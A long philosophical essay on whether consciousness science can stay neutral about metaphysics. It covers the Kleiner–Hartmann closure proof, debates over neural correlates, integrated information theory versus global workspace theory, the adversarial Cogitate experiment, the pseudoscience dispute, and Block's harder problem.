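A report is usually good evidence because the thing reported helped to cause it. A witness who says it was raining is believable because the rain affected her. But epiphenomenalists hold that pain never causes anyone to say "It hurts".

They can reply that two things can go together reliably without one causing the other. A drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall and often brings a storm, so sailors can rely on the barometer even though the storm doesn't move the needle. In the same way, one brain process might cause both the pain and the words, with a law of nature connecting the process to the pain. As long as that law holds, a sincere "It hurts" is a reliable sign of pain.

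This reply is consistent, but nobody can compare other people's reports with their pains the way sailors could compare barometers with storms. On this view, brain activity also produces people's conviction that their own reports match their own pains, and would produce it even if there were no pain. Epiphenomenalists therefore have to assume the law without being able to check it.

Physicalists cannot make the comparison either, but they can treat reports like other measurements, in which the thing measured affects the instrument. This is a reason to doubt epiphenomenalism, but not to think that experiments are biased against it. An epiphenomenalist who accepts the law can still record the same key presses and draw the same conclusions about who felt what.

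### A proof about stored data

*The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice* (Kleiner and Hartmann, 2021) argues that physicalists have a similar problem. It claims to prove that no experiment can distinguish between theories of consciousness that respect causal closure.

The proof starts from the fact that researchers have to store or transmit a result before anyone can analyse it. A hard disk stores data in tiny magnetic regions, each of which points in one of two directions. Two disks cannot hold different data unless at least one region points differently. Ink on paper, sound waves and the signal in a cable from a response button work the same way. So the physical events determine the data, whatever caused those events.

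Let P be all the physical events that natural science describes or eventually could describe, and let P₁ and P₂ be the physical events that two theories of consciousness say occur. Kleiner and Hartmann count a theory as respecting closure if every physical event it describes is also in P, perhaps under another name. The theory then makes no change to what natural science says. Let d be the function that takes a set of physical events and gives the data they would leave on the storage device. Both theories have to accept that the device exists, and both describe it as natural science does. It follows that

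d(P₁) = d(P) = d(P₂).

Both theories therefore imply the same data. The proof holds for any experiment, so no experiment can distinguish the theories. If physical laws leave some events to chance, d gives a range of possible data, which is the same for both theories.

Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that causal closure is "unscientific". They apply the proof to global workspace theory, integrated information theory and illusionism, among others. In their view, experimenters who test such theories either tacitly assume that the theories change the physical account of events or draw conclusions their data cannot support. If they are making that assumption, they should say how the account changes. A theory like Chalmers and McQueen's, on which consciousness collapses quantum states, avoids the problem because it does change the physical account.

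### What the proof establishes

Two weather forecasters can both believe that the weather obeys the laws of physics and still disagree about whether Tuesday will bring rain or sun. A rain gauge will show who was right. By Kleiner and Hartmann's definition, the forecaster who was wrong did not respect closure, because she described an event that a complete natural science would not include. But she was mistaken about what the physical causes would produce, and did not suggest that anything non-physical affects the weather.

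Theories of consciousness also make claims about physical facts that nobody yet knows. Workspace theorists predict a brief burst of activity, called ignition, in frontal and parietal areas whenever the contents of consciousness change. Integrated information theorists predict activity at the back of the brain that lasts as long as the experience does. Mudrik and colleagues report that recent no-report experiments found some support for both predictions, although ignition mostly occurred when a picture appeared and not when it disappeared. Both groups can accept causal closure and still learn from these results.

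A failed prediction may not refute the whole of workspace theory. Negro, Corcoran and colleagues, in *The Philosophy of Science of Consciousness Science*, point out that the idea of ignition draws heavily on a computer model with simulated neurons and electrical currents. The theory does not require those details, and a different model could predict a somewhat different signal. This difficulty is common in science and has nothing to do with closure.

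Kleiner and Hartmann accept that a theory can be wrong about physical events and that experiments may show this. They argue that the physical events would be the same whichever theory of consciousness were true. This is correct if one holds all the physical facts fixed, but researchers don't know those facts, and most of their work is discovering them.

The proof also seems to beg the question against some functionalists. If "pain" just means the state that does a certain job, researchers who find the process that does that job need no further experiment to tell which process is pain. Kleiner and Hartmann exempt temperature from their proof because anyone who changed the theory of temperature would also have to change the account of the particles. Functionalists can say the same about pain. Answering them would require showing that experience is not like temperature, which believers in the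 hard problem have long been trying to do.

Many physicalists do accept that the physical facts leave a gap in understanding, and part of the proof still applies to their view. Suppose researchers knew every physical fact about the rivalry experiment. Activity loops through the visual cortex, then the brain broadcasts the information widely, and then the participant presses a key. One theorist says the experience is the looping activity, and another says it is the broadcasting. Both expect the same key press at the same moment. To decide between them, researchers would need an assumption such as "People experience only what they can report", which favours broadcasting.

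Researchers who avoid metaphysics face the same problem. If some theorists say only that experience *goes with* the loops, and others that it goes with the broadcasting, both groups still expect the same key press. So the difficulty is in measuring experience, and neither adopting physicalism nor staying neutral removes it.

### Whose reports count?

Kleiner had developed a related argument with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. According to Ganesh's summary in *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020), if a theory's predictions can vary independently of people's reports, and those reports are valid, then the theory is false before anyone tests it.

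For example, suppose that, according to one theory, only networks with loops are conscious. In principle, an engineer could replace such a network with a much larger one that has no loops but gives the same answers. The theory predicts that the experience is gone, but the new network still reports it. If the reports from both networks are valid, the theory is wrong.

A defender of the theory will refuse to trust reports from the second network. That may be reasonable, but it makes trust in a report depend on one's view of what produced it. Trusting reports from any system that gives the right answers assumes something close to functionalism, while ceasing to trust them when the wiring changes assumes that functionalism is false.

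This problem hardly arises with healthy human adults, whose brains are much alike. An identity theorist and a functionalist can both trust what participants report in a rivalry experiment. The assumption that reports are valid is fairly neutral in the cases where researchers developed it, but becomes less neutral as they apply it to systems less like those participants.

### Neutral about what?

Pauen argues that the search for neural correlates is not neutral even in studies of human adults, though he does not mean that it assumes physicalism. He distinguishes neutrality about whether mental states are physical, how to explain experience, and which theory of the brain is right. He thinks researchers can achieve the first kind with a small change to the definition of a neural correlate. The standard definition requires brain activity to be sufficient for experience, which Eccles and Libet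 denied because they thought something non-physical had to contribute. Pauen would change the definition to allow for non-neural conditions.

He denies that researchers can be neutral about explanations and brain theories. His main example is a dispute between the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and Ned Block. Dehaene thinks consciousness makes information widely available in the brain, so a conscious person should be able to report it. He therefore treats reports as the primary data and counts the frontal activity that makes them possible as part of the neural correlate of consciousness. Block thinks people can experience more than they can report, so he suspects that this activity is involved in reporting an experience but not in having it. An experimenter identifying the correlate must either include the activity or leave it out.

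Chalmers acknowledged that trusting reports takes "something of a leap of faith". But he thought the principles behind that trust came from reflecting on the concept of consciousness and on one's own experience, not from a scientific theory.

Pauen replies that evidence can count against such principles. People with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist that they can see, and neurologists do not believe them. In priming experiments, information that people do not consciously notice still affects what they do, so an effect on behaviour is not enough to show that something was conscious.

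These cases show that the principles have exceptions, but identifying the exceptions also requires assumptions. Tests can establish that a person with Anton's syndrome is not getting information through the eyes, but not that the person has no visual experience, since vivid imagery might also lead someone to claim to see. To rule out such imagery, a neurologist needs some other view about when to trust what people say they experience.

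Pauen accepts this, because he thinks presuppositions help research. For example, William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle accidentally split water into two gases while building a battery, and they saw that this mattered because chemists were already arguing about whether water was an element or a compound. Supporters of the older phlogiston theory reinterpreted the result. They also had a good objection, since nobody could explain how hydrogen and oxygen from one molecule could appear at two separate wires. According to the historian Hasok Chang, chemists accepted that water was a compound decades before they could answer this objection, mainly because the idea suited their way of doing chemistry.

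Pain research has also built on presuppositions. Earlier studies had distinguished the sensory side of pain, such as where it is, from its unpleasantness. In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues compared people's brain activity when they were in pain and when they knew that someone else was. The anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, areas associated with unpleasantness, were active in both cases. An area associated with the location and quality of pain was active only when the pain was their own. Because earlier studies had separated these two sides of pain, the researchers could conclude that empathy involves the unpleasantness of pain but not its sensory detail.

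Pauen hopes that such progress might eventually help to solve the hard problem, but his examples do not solve it. A dualist can accept that pain has two sides, each with its own correlate. Such findings improve the description of what needs explaining, but they do not yet explain why any of the activity hurts.

### Causes, parts and coloured pegs

Other critics think "correlate" is the wrong word for what neuroscientists look for. In *Neural correlates of consciousness reconsidered*, Neisser (2015) argues that neuroscientists are really looking for mechanisms that are causally relevant to experience, and suggests that the first C in "NCC" might stand for "causes". He says the field needs better philosophy of science more than it needs more philosophy of mind.

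This may describe the experiments well, but taken literally it would make the field less neutral, since an identity theorist cannot accept that the brain process causes the experience. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, prefers to ask which neural activity *constitutes* consciousness, a framing an epiphenomenalist cannot accept. A reply to Neisser, *Neural correlates and causal mechanisms* (2012), agreed that more philosophy of science would help but argued that the usual definition can do more than he allowed. Although "correlate" is vague, that lets people with different views describe the same result.

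Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, allow that the search for correlates may be metaphysically neutral but argue that it assumes a particular structure for consciousness. They compare this structure to a Lite-Brite, a toy in which coloured pegs fit into a light box to make a picture. Each peg shines in its own colour regardless of the other pegs, one peg controls each spot, and a brighter bulb brightens them all.

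If consciousness were like this, researchers could look for the correlate of seeing a face without worrying about what else the person was experiencing. A typical human brain would have only one such correlate, the same in waking life and in dreams. Klein and colleagues say that researchers rarely consider the alternatives. The same activity might be enough for seeing a face in one context but not in another, or dreaming of a face might have a different basis from seeing one.

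Klein and colleagues also think the usual experiments cannot find activity that is sufficient for an experience, as the definition of a neural correlate requires. When researchers compare seeing a face with seeing a house, they discard whatever activity both experiences need. The remaining activity can't be sufficient by itself, since nobody expects a piece of the brain's face area to see a face if someone runs a current through it in a dish. Klein and colleagues recommend looking for "difference-makers" by asking how experience would change if someone changed the activity. Naturalistic dualists and physicalists can both accept that changing the brain changes the experience.

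So these criticisms mostly leave metaphysical neutrality intact. A dualist might think that experience is built up like a Lite-Brite picture, and a physicalist might deny it. The critics show that someone can stay neutral about what experience is and still make doubtful assumptions about how it works.

### Counting every model as unconscious

Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac doubt that any of the usual data can show that a model of consciousness is conscious. A model might fit brain scans, reports and no-report data perfectly and still capture only what accompanies experience. A researcher could avoid this problem by declaring that consciousness *is* some measurable process, but the data would then confirm only a theory of that process.

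Bridewell and Isaac (2021), in *Apophatic science*, propose a method for people who don't want to make such a declaration. They name it after apophatic theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not. Researchers build computer models that reproduce more and more of what people do when they are conscious, but as a rule of method they count every model as not conscious. Each success is then supposed to show that the model's mechanisms are not enough for consciousness, and the next model has to do more.

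Some animals investigate a mark on their forehead when they see it in a mirror, and some researchers have taken this as a sign of self-awareness. Engineers have built robots that pass this test, one of them by mechanically proving theorems. Bridewell and Isaac conclude that passing the test is not enough for self-consciousness.

Bridewell and Isaac treat a model by Dehaene in the same way. The model learned a version of the Stroop task, in which the word "red" might appear in green and people have to respond to either the word or its color while ignoring the other. Dehaene described information as conscious if it gained access to the model's workspace. Bridewell and Isaac say the model shows that the task does not require consciousness.

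That conclusion follows only if the model really is unconscious, which a functionalist might deny. Bridewell and Isaac insist that their rule is a tool for improving models, not a factual claim. But in that case, a successful model shows what a computer can do and leaves open whether the computer did it consciously. The method is neutral as long as researchers use it to organise their work and don't draw conclusions from it about what consciousness is not.

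Bridewell and Isaac think the project could end with researchers either modeling everything that people associate with consciousness or finding something they cannot model. Wandrey and Halina, in *Computational Modeling and Consciousness*, think that neither outcome would settle much. Opponents of functionalism could say that a complete model only imitates consciousness. A failure might only show that the computers were too weak, for instance to simulate quantum processes in the brain. Wandrey and Halina conclude that the agnosticism they find at the start of the project would remain at the end.

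Replying in *Computational Modeling and Consciousness 5*, Bridewell and Isaac (2023) largely agree about the first outcome. A complete model would not prove functionalism, though it might change people's intuitions for or against it. As computers got better at conversation, some people became more willing to call them intelligent, while others, including Bridewell and Isaac, decided that conversation was a poorer test of intelligence than they had thought.

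### Improving a measure without a standard

Scientists have improved measurements before without a perfect standard to check them against. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, gives the example of temperature. At first people could judge it only by touch. They noticed that liquids expanded when things felt hotter, and supposed that one property caused both the feeling and the expansion. They could then build thermometers, which also worked on things too hot to touch and could show when a person's sense of touch was wrong.

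Researchers could try the same with consciousness. They would start with reports that everyone trusts and look for abilities that go with them, such as quickly noticing that a learned pattern no longer holds. They could then use those abilities to correct doubtful reports. People who say they have mental images, for instance, tend to show other signs. Imagining a picture makes them more likely to see it in binocular rivalry, when each eye is shown a different picture. It also affects the size of their pupils, and frightening stories frighten them more than they frighten people without images. If someone reported vivid images but showed none of these signs, the report might be mistaken.

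The method works best when there is only one thing to find. McKilliam uses Newton's method for solving equations to show how different starting points can otherwise lead to different answers. A number whose square is 2 can be found by repeatedly replacing a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1 gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, while starting from −1 gives the negatives of these numbers. Similarly, researchers who begin by trusting reports may end up studying self-monitoring, while those who begin with correct choices may end up studying perception.

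The dispute about blindsight shows how this could happen. After damage to the visual cortex, some people say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess well above chance what is there. Many researchers believe them and call this unconscious vision. The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks they have faint conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing.

A simple calculation shows why behaviour alone does not settle this. Suppose a flash raises the average level of some brain signal from zero to one unit, and random noise in the signal has a standard deviation of one unit. If the person has to say which of two moments contained the flash, and picks the one with the stronger signal, they will be right about 76 per cent of the time. If they say "I saw something" only when the signal is above three units, they will say it for only about 2 per cent of flashes. One weak signal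 can therefore produce both good guesses and almost constant denial, but the calculation leaves open whether the signal comes with any experience.

Testing theories against each other may not help. McKilliam notes that each major theory concerns something real in the brain, and that researchers tend to disagree about whether experience is present in the cases that could decide between the theories. They may then interpret the results using the theory they already favour. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) similarly complains that experiments rarely settle disputes about what consciousness is, as opposed to what it does.

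McKilliam thinks researchers can work on measurement without taking a position on the hard problem. This seems mostly right, since physicalists can disagree with one another about blindsight, and so can dualists. But metaphysics may matter if the signs of consciousness turn out to form several groups that can occur without one another. A naturalistic dualist will think that a person with blindsight either has some visual experience or has none, even if nobody can find out which. A functionalist could say that the person's vision performs some of the functions of conscious seeing and not others, and that there is no further fact for a better measure to discover.

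## Can a theory explain consciousness without saying what it is?

The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex and seems about as complicated. Yet people can lose much of it and remain fully conscious, while damage to the cortex can take away their sight or even all consciousness. These differences show that experience is correlated with the cortex and not the cerebellum, but they don't explain why. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, conclude that correlates are not enough and want a theory of "what experience is and what type of physical systems can have it".

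A theory might identify which systems have experience without saying what experience is. To solve Seth's "real problem", a theory must also explain why each experience has the character it has, but this too seems to leave the metaphysical question open. Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) does answer that question, with an unusually bold account of what exists, so it is a good test of what a theory of consciousness loses without its metaphysics.

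### From experience to phi

Most theorists start with the brain and ask how it could produce experience. Tononi starts with experience and asks what a physical system must be like to account for it. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has. They call these axioms, and derive a requirement on physical systems from each:

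| Axiom | What it means for an experience | What it requires of a physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for its subject | The system affects itself |
| Information | It is this experience and no other | The system's present state picks out a particular cause and effect within it |
| Integration | It is a single whole | Nobody can divide the system without losing some of its effects on itself |
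| Exclusion | It contains what it contains, no less and no more | The system has a definite boundary |
| Composition | It has parts that relate to one another | Groups of units in the system have causes and effects that overlap |

Tononi and Boly test each axiom by trying to imagine an exception. For example, someone looking round a bedroom sees its left and right sides together. Tononi and Boly find it inconceivable that a single experience could have a left side that she sees and a right side that somebody else sees.

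The quantity called phi (φ) measures integration. In a simple example, two lamps, A and B, are wired so that each copies the other's state once a second. If A is on and B is off, then a second later A will be off and B on. If the wire from A to B is cut, so that B goes on or off at random, the probability of that outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, and one can score the loss as log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1. But if A had never responded to B, cutting the wire from B to A would have changed nothing, and the loss would have been zero. IIT scores a system by the cut that causes the smallest loss, so a pair of lamps in which only one influences the other has a phi of zero. The full calculation covers causes as well as effects.

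Many overlapping groups of cells in a brain have some phi. According to IIT, only the group with the highest value supports an experience, and the smaller groups inside it and the larger groups around it do not. This suggests why the cerebellum seems to contribute little to consciousness. Its cells form many small circuits that hardly affect one another, so dividing any large group of them would disrupt little. Much of the cortex, especially toward the back, forms a dense lattice that division would disrupt more.

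Tononi and Boly use phi to identify where the experience is. To account for what it is like, they look at the causes and effects of every group of units within the system, and at how these overlap. A system of n units, each with two states, has at most 2ⁿ − 1 such groups and 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations among them. Three units can have up to 7 groups and 127 relations, while ten can have up to 1,023 groups and a number of relations that is 308 digits long. The phi values of all the groups and relations add up to Φ, which is supposed to measure how much consciousness there is. Tononi and Boly claim that this structure accounts for every property of the experience.

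The formula for phi depends on metaphysical claims about existence as well as on the axioms. Tononi and Boly score a system by its weakest link because "nothing exists more than the least it exists", and they count only the group with the highest phi because "what exists is what exists the most". These claims help determine the quantity that experimenters would have to measure.

### Do neurons exist?

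Tononi and Boly hold that only conscious beings exist in the full sense, because only they exist for themselves. They say tables, planets and human bodies exist in a lesser sense, for someone else. In a paper on free will, Tononi and four colleagues apply this view to the brain. They argue that since a conscious person exists as one large system, the neurons in that system "cannot also exist". They think only what exists can be a cause, so they conclude that people, not their neurons, cause their actions.

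In *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part II*, Birch reads this as a kind of idealism and compares it with Leibniz's view that the world consists of conscious "monads". On this reading, a brain is what one conscious being looks like to another. A surgeon can change a patient's experience by stimulating the patient's neurons, but the neurons are only stable appearances through which one conscious being can affect another. Unlike Leibniz's monads, the conscious beings in IIT do affect each other.

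In *Is IIT empirically testable, and what does it say about the metaphysics*, Mørch suggests a milder reading, on which the claim about neurons is mainly about parts and wholes. Some philosophers say there are no tables, only particles arranged like a table. IIT would reverse this, so that the whole system exists and its parts do not. The physical world would be real but have a surprising structure. Mørch thinks Russellian panpsychism would be a natural interpretation, but Tononi has told Birch that IIT is not a version of it.

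Tononi and Boly leave the theory hard to classify. They call their method a form of physicalism, but they use "physical" to mean only what people can observe and manipulate. They also deny that experience and the physical are two separate kinds of thing. Even on Mørch's reading, though, IIT denies something that nearly every neuroscientist assumes.

### Workspace theory and materialism

Global workspace theory, which ties experience to broadcasting in the brain, has no such difficulty. In *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part 1*, Birch calls it cognitive neuroscience as usual. The "Overton window" is the range of positions that people can propose without others questioning whether they belong in the debate. Birch thinks theories like this one helped bring consciousness inside the window.

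Critics object that one can still ask why broadcasting should feel like anything. Birch answers that the theory can help dissolve this question rather than solve it. Suppose the brain has a gate that lets only some of its representations through to thought. A thinker could then form a concept by inwardly pointing at whatever came through, as "that sort of thing", without describing it in physical terms. They could always imagine that "that sort of thing" was different from anything in a scientific description, even if the two were the same. So people would find zombies conceivable even if materialism were true.

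This weakens one argument for dualism, but a dualist can accept all of it. The gate might explain why experience puzzles people, while a law of nature connects the gate to the experience itself. So a person can use workspace theory without being a materialist. Mørch points out that materialism is a metaphysical theory too. It is less noticeable in workspace theory because most neuroscientists already accept it.

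### Taking the metaphysics out

In their 2023 exchange, Mørch proposed treating integrated information theory (IIT) in the same way. Its main empirical claim is that experience goes with maxima of phi, its measure of integrated information. A materialist could say that the experience is the integrated system, a dualist that a law connects them, and a panpsychist that experience is the inner nature of the system. On any of these views, researchers could try to test the claim against those of other theories.

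Mørch lists several obstacles to such a test. Phi is very hard to calculate, researchers have few signs of experience that do not depend on some theory, and theorists disagree about whether someone can experience a thing without being able to report it or use it in reasoning. These problems are serious, but physicalists also face them when they argue with one another, so IIT's metaphysics does not cause them.

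Birch, in *Consciousness and the Overton window of science, Part IV*, doubts that the empirical claim can stand alone. Even if everyone eventually agreed that the correlate of visual experience is at the back of the cortex, there would still be several explanations of what makes this area special. The explanation might be its high phi, the signals that loop back to earlier visual areas, or a fragile kind of short-term memory. Birch expects that more correlations will not decide among these, so researchers will have to ask which theory explains the most. Birch argues that a version of IIT that only reports a correlation "has no chance of winning that contest" because it explains nothing.

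A theory can explain some things about consciousness without saying what it is. Isaac Newton declined to say what gravity was, but his law explained the tides and the paths of the planets. Similarly, if experience goes with maxima of phi (a measure of integrated information), that would explain why someone can lose much of the cerebellum and stay conscious, or why a patient stops feeling anything when an anaesthetic breaks up the integrated system in the cortex. It might also explain some of the character of experience. It would not explain why experience goes with maxima of phi at all, just as Newton's law does not explain why masses attract each other.

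A metaphysically neutral workspace theory would have the same gap as neutral IIT. The philosopher Philip Goff accepts such a gap in the science. In Scientific American's *Understanding Consciousness Goes Beyond Exploring Brain Chemistry*, he argues that scientists should find out which brain activity goes with experience and leave philosophers to explain why any brain activity does, because experiments cannot make progress on that question.

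Removing the metaphysics does weaken the case for IIT. Mørch acknowledges that the derivation from the axioms may be an essential part of the evidence for the empirical claim. Without it, phi is one measure of complexity among many, and researchers would need data to show that it is the right one. Astronomers could ignore Johannes Kepler's beliefs about cosmic harmony because his laws of planetary motion matched how the planets moved. Nobody has yet been able to check phi against conscious experience in that way.

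### Who decides what counts as an explanation?

Birch's deeper objection concerns the full theory. IIT's supporters think it is the only good explanation available. Many neuroscientists do not recognise it as an explanation at all, because they expect an explanation to describe mechanisms and functions, not to claim that neurons exist only for observers. Birch concludes that a person's metaphysics shapes what they count as a good explanation, so each side begs the question when it claims to have the best explanation.

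*Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) describes how theorists all use the word "consciousness" but disagree about what it means and interpret experimental results in their own terms. The paper contrasts them with nuclear physicists, who also have many incompatible models but agree on what to measure.

Replying to Birch in the comments, Larissa Albantakis, one of the developers of IIT, accepted that choosing the best explanation will matter, but thought that researchers can already do so at the physical level. Workspace theorists say a brain must have a global workspace to be conscious, and IIT's supporters say it must have a maximum of integrated information. Researchers can ask which of these better accounts for when people are conscious and what they experience. Albantakis stressed that the physical obeys the same rules whether it is all there is, as materialists believe,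 or only what people can observe and manipulate, as Tononi believes. IIT also makes predictions about the brain's wiring, such as that the part that supports the experience of space should be connected like a grid.

Birch asked whether such an account describes a structure rather than a mechanism, since IIT rejects functionalism. Albantakis answered that the structure captures the causal role of every unit within the system. IIT is not functionalist because it leaves out how the system as a whole responds to outside inputs.

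Albantakis seems right that the theories can compete without first settling what exists. If one theory uses a single formula to account for the cerebellum, dreamless sleep and the experience of space, while its rival needs a separate assumption for each, an idealist and a materialist can both see the first theory's advantage. Both also have the same reason to distrust a theory whose supporters adjust it after every failed prediction.

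We cannot use these shared standards to show that neurons exist only for observers. If a materialist and an idealist accept the same formula, they explain the same findings and differ only about what the formula describes. Each could call their view simpler, but they would then need to show that this kind of simplicity is a sign of truth. So Birch's objection is persuasive about the metaphysics, but much less persuasive about the choice between phi and broadcasting.

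### Testing the two theories

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment in which the Cogitate Consortium compared the two theories' predictions about the brain. Supporters of each theory and neutral researchers designed the experiment together and agreed in advance which results would count against which theory. Only the neutral teams collected and analysed the data. Tononi, Koch, Dehaene and Chalmers are all co-authors, although they disagree about what experience is.

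The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless shapes that resembled letters. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forward. Participants looked out for two targets, but the researchers were mostly interested in the other pictures. These were easy to see, so faintness could not explain why any predicted activity was missing.

The researchers recorded 120 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

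| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what someone sees? | At the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front | At the front as well | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while someone goes on seeing a picture? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, and the front responded when the picture appeared but not when it disappeared |
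| Which areas act together? | Areas at the back stay synchronised | Areas at the back synchronise briefly with the front | The back did not stay synchronised, and evidence of a brief link with the front depended on the measure |

In the recordings from inside the skull, activity at the back of the cortex distinguished faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Activity at the front did so with about 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the frontal recordings to those from the back did not improve accuracy. This fits IIT, but it also fits workspace theory, which holds that the front broadcasts information without adding to it.

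The most serious problem for workspace theory is the missing response when a picture disappeared. Participants' experience clearly changed at that moment, but none of the 655 frontal electrodes in the main analysis showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the picture appeared and one when it disappeared. The same areas had responded strongly when the picture appeared, so weak equipment is unlikely to explain the missing response.

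IIT passed the agreed test for lasting activity, although only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded it. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen. The lack of lasting synchrony was a more direct failure for IIT, but the researchers had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas where they needed to look for synchrony.

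Ferrante and colleagues concede that it is hard to test directly whether consciousness depends on integrated information or on a global workspace. They tested predictions by each theory's supporters about where in the brain consciousness would be found. Nobody calculated phi, the measure of integrated information, for any participant. Tononi could therefore decide that the area with the highest phi is somewhere else, and a workspace theorist could give the front of the brain a smaller role.

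The experiments tested neither side's metaphysics. A dualist who thinks that experience always accompanies broadcasting would have made the same predictions as a materialist who thinks that experience is broadcasting, and would have been wrong in the same way. A materialist who accepts phi would have made the same failed prediction about synchrony as Tononi. Even if one theory had passed every test, that would not have shown whether minds or neurons are more basic.

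The experiment did challenge the theories' claims about the brain. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper, concludes that neither theory's central prediction held up fully, but argues that the more important lesson is about measurement. Several other theories share some of the predictions, so a prediction's success or failure does not clearly count for or against only one theory.

Researchers are now preparing to test both theories further in monkeys and mice, as *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) explains. In animals, experimenters can record from many single neurons, which they can rarely do in people.

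### The charge of pseudoscience

The consortium first announced its results in June 2023. On 16 September, apparently in response to the media coverage, 124 scientists and philosophers published an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience, according to Down To Earth's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*. Chalmers said IIT had many problems, but that using this label was like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute.

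The signatories did not deny that IIT might have intellectual merit. *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (Daily Nous, 2023) reports that they worried a theory nobody could test might influence decisions about coma patients, stem cell research, animal testing and abortion. Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, objected in *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* (Scientific American) that the same complaint applies to other theories, because nobody has perfect brain scans.

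Many of the signatories set out their case more fully in *Nature Neuroscience*. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. It combines several charges, most of which are not about metaphysics.

One objection to IIT is that nobody can calculate phi for a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, but there are 2³⁰¹ − 1 ways to divide them into two groups, or about 4 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Klincewicz and colleagues call the calculation impossible in principle, though "impossible in practice" would be fairer, since IIT still defines an exact value. Chemists cannot solve the exact equations for large molecules either, but they have approximations that they have checked against experiments, and IIT's supporters have nothing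 comparable.

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) cite studies in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the resulting activity is. The activity is less complex under anaesthesia and in dreamless sleep than when people are awake. Klincewicz and colleagues accept that this is good science but deny that it supports IIT. They argue that almost any sensible measure of complexity would show the same difference, and that other theories predict it too. This is their best argument, and people can accept it whatever they think experience is.

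Critics also object to what IIT implies about which systems are conscious. According to IIT, ordinary computers are not conscious, but some simple grids of logic gates are, even when every gate is inactive. Klincewicz and colleagues compare this to saying that the grids have souls, because their consciousness would have no observable consequences. But the claim that the grids feel nothing is just as hard to check. Workspace theorists can avoid the problem by limiting their theory to brains, but Tononi's theory is general, so he has to accept what it implies.

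Klincewicz and colleagues accuse IIT's supporters of metaphysical overreach for presenting claims about the nature of reality, free will and the non-existence of neurons as part of a scientific theory. They allow that a weaker version of IIT, without the axioms, might fit into ordinary cognitive neuroscience. This concession brings IIT's harshest critics close to Mørch's proposal.

In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied that IIT accounts for consciousness in objective, testable terms. They thought the accusation exposed a crisis in the dominant view, which treats consciousness as a kind of computation. According to The New York Times (2025), they also complained that the open letter had "much fervor and little fact".

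Both sides worried about the reputation of consciousness science, which became orthodox only three decades ago (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025). Klincewicz and colleagues feared that bold claims about neurons would discredit the field. Birch worried instead that young researchers would avoid unusual ideas to protect their careers.

Tononi and Boly still defend IIT's metaphysics. They call IIT a "testable scientific ontology", meaning a theory of what exists that experiments can check. This is only partly right, because experiments could count against Tononi's claim that neurons do not fully exist, but could not favour it over a rival view that accepts the same formula. Tononi's account of existence implies that experience goes with maxima of phi, so a finding that it does not would count against the account. A finding that it does would equally support a materialist who identifies experience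 with integrated information and a dualist who thinks that a law connects them.

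## Does the answer matter for deciding which animals and machines are conscious?

A materialist and a dualist who accept the same rule for what is conscious should agree about every animal and machine it covers. But researchers work out such rules by studying people, who can say what they experience. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, points out that experimenters can stimulate a vervet monkey, give it tasks and record its brain, but the monkey cannot tell them what it was like. To decide whether the monkey is conscious, they have to extend a rule they learned from humans. It is harder to know which rule to extend when a creature is less like a human.

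### The harder problem

Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, uses Commander Data, an android from the TV series *Star Trek*, as an extreme case of this difficulty. In one episode, a court must decide whether someone may switch Data off and take him apart without knowing how to reassemble him. Block supposes that Data's states do the jobs we ordinarily take human mental states to do. If someone sticks a pin in him, for example, he says "ouch" and tries to avoid the pin. But his brain is made of silicon chips, and the parts that do the job of human experience share no physical properties with human brain mechanisms except ones that toasters also have, such as containing molecules.

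Block calls the resulting puzzle the "harder problem" because it adds a question about other minds to the hard problem. Data's behaviour is some reason to think he is conscious, but Block thinks a discovery about what produces such behaviour could cancel that reason. Suppose the state that plays the role of pain in some creature is the process that regulates the pituitary gland in humans, a process nobody feels. The creature might still be in pain, but its groans would be weaker evidence of it. Nobody can make a discovery like this about Data, because his chips are no more like the unconscious processes in a human brain than the conscious ones.

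Pain helps to make people groan, but Block argues that we can't infer that Data is probably in pain if he groans in the same way, because similar effects can have different causes. He compares two computers that do the same calculations, one with electricity and one with fluid in pipes. The fluid helps produce the second computer's results, but it would be a mistake to infer that the first contains fluid. Similarly, pain may help cause groans in humans while something unfelt plays the same role in Data.

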